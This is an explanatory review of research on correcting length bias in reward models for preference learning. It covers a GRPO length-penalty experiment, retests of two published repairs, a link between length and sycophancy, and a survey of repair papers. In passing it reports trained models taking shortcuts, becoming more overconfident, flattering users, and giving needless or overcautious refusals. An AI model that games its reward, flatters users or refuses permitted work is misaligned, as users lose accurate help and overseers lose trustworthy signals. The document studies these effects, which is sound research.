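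But the model became more overconfident mainly because it made more errors. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of the increase coming from lower accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence. A harsh penalty that mainly damaged the model's ability to answer open questions would produce much the same results, and that would be closer to overcorrection. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model favoured confident answers more strongly in the penalised policy's output, or whether the policy refused more often, although they think more refusals are unlikely.

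The strength of the penalty matters too. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only about 12 tokens, so there was little growth to correct. The 4-point penalty brought length back to about where it started, and its effects on accuracy and confidence could be due to chance. Clear harm appeared only at 8 points, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. That resembles the last row of the worked example, where the correction overshoots and creates a bias against length. However, training cut answers off at 256 tokens, which may have hidden a stronger pull towards length. The researchers also chose the penalties in advance and did not match them to the reward model's measured reliance on length, so it is unclear what strength would have removed the bias exactly.

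The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the researchers chose which side effects to measure. Measuring other side effects might have revealed a different substitute. They cite a 2025 study in which three larger models trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, which its authors attributed to overcautious refusals. That study gave only examples of the refusals and did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

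### Testing two published repairs again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing length corrections on five reward models. The first, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction for wordiness inside the model. The second, from Huang and colleagues' *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from each score. For each prompt, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers written by a small Llama model.

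Across all AlpacaEval answers together, the calibration cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

A small example shows how both can be true. A reward model gives 1 point each to two answers to a factual question, with 100 and 200 tokens, and 2 points each to two answers to an essay question, with 300 and 400 tokens. Length doesn't affect the score within either question, but the best straight line through the four answers rises by 0.4 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero, but the shorter answer to each question now scores 0.4 points higher than the longer one.

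The next table gives the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. It also gives the length-controlled win rate of answers chosen after each correction against those chosen without one, where 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After removing a direction | After calibration | Wins after removing a direction | Wins after calibration |
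|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The calibration left all four newer models favouring shorter answers, but on school mathematics problems it left all five models favouring longer solutions. Perhaps harder problems had longer solutions and lower scores, so the curve of score against length sloped downwards and subtracting it rewarded length. The accuracy of the solutions chosen using AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

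The correlations are better evidence than the win rates, which mostly stayed within two points of 50%. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. They measured only length here, so the losses could be substitution or overcorrection.

The comparison favours a method that Lamparth and Fein helped develop, and it used one untuned setting for the calibration. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports better results, with an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models and higher length-controlled win rates. Those win rates come from trained policies, a more realistic test than picking one of 64 answers. They suggest that the method can improve a policy overall, but they don't rule out side effects on other features.

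### Length and flattery

Substitution requires correlated features, and length may be correlated with flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged all of the writers to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that an LLM judge labelled as endorsing the writer's behaviour were 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter than the others, with a 95% interval of 108.9 to 140.0 characters.

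A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, since telling people they were wrong seems to take more explanation. But the same models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, and whether that verdict favoured the person had no reliable link with the length of the longer answer. The two measures agreed on only 72% of answers. In an earlier abstract, Lamparth and colleagues said that the link reversed when human and LLM judges disagreed, but this claim is absent from the later version. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty did not clearly increase sycophancy, but the experiment tested whether the model gave up a right answer, not whether it endorsed bad behaviour.

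### What published repairs have reported

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on repairing preference learning and found none with enough evidence to certify success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12, including ODIN, FiMi-RM and the rewritten pairs of Kim and colleagues, reported better policies but did not check for a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on policy quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policy's answers had become.

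This finding concerns missing measurements, and many of the repairs may have worked. The five are not necessarily failed methods either. Bu and colleagues are included because balancing the data, which they tested as a rival to their own method, made the policy worse. Two others are included because of the new tests described above, and for Fein and colleagues the failure occurred with one reward model out of five.

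One of the 13 shows that an audit can catch a side effect. Because RM-Bench tests for needless refusals, Wang and colleagues noticed that their reweighting had made the reward model more likely to favour such refusals. They describe the intervention against length as "overenthusiastic". Lamparth and colleagues think the reward may have shifted towards refusals, or the method may have removed something useful about length. Wang and colleagues trained no policy, so nobody knows what one would have learned from this reward model.

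### Newer and contrary results

Nobody appears to have repeated the GRPO experiment independently. The closest later result is more encouraging. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and uses it to train two policies with GRPO, one being the Llama model that Lamparth and colleagues used. The edited reward model reduced verbosity and sycophancy while preserving answer quality, so making answers shorter need not make them more sycophantic. Whether the edit also avoids the problem in the earlier experiment depends on how it affects stated confidence and factual accuracy, which are separate from verbosity and sycophancy.

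A forum post titled *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics using GRPO with a length penalty. The trained models took more shortcuts, but their written reasoning also became more faithful, meaning it more often acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer, even when the reasoning compared was of equal length. The post reports no side effect of much concern. Because the models learned from mathematics problems, the result provides little evidence about raters' biases, but it supports the view that a length penalty changes more than length and shows that some of those changes can be beneficial.

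### What a convincing test would report

To test convincingly whether a correction removes a bias or moves it, developers would train two policies from the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the repaired reward, and compare their answers. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much results vary by chance. For a first check that takes less compute, developers can use best-of-n selection or a short training run. They should measure any remaining preference for length among answers to the same prompt, since selection and training act on differences among those answers.

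The measure of quality has to be independent of the reward. Factual questions with known answers work well, as TriviaQA did, but they cover only part of what people want. An LLM judge may share the reward model's biases, so human raters should also compare some of the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, no matter which one the correction targets. The results of Wang and colleagues are a reason to track refusals too.

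Developers should also try the repair at several strengths, including one just strong enough to cancel the measured bias. If a weaker version improves the answers and the full version harms them, the full version was too strong. If every strength harms them, the feature probably carried useful information. Developers should also report the spread of the reward scores before and after the repair, because shrinking the scores weakens their effect on the policy without changing the rankings.

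Since the proof produces all four outcomes by changing only the starting policy, the test should use at least two starting models from different families. For the same reason, developers should estimate the correction from both human and LLM labels and see whether the outcome changes. A correction that passes has been tested only for the features on the list, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming no more than "no substitution within the measured panel".
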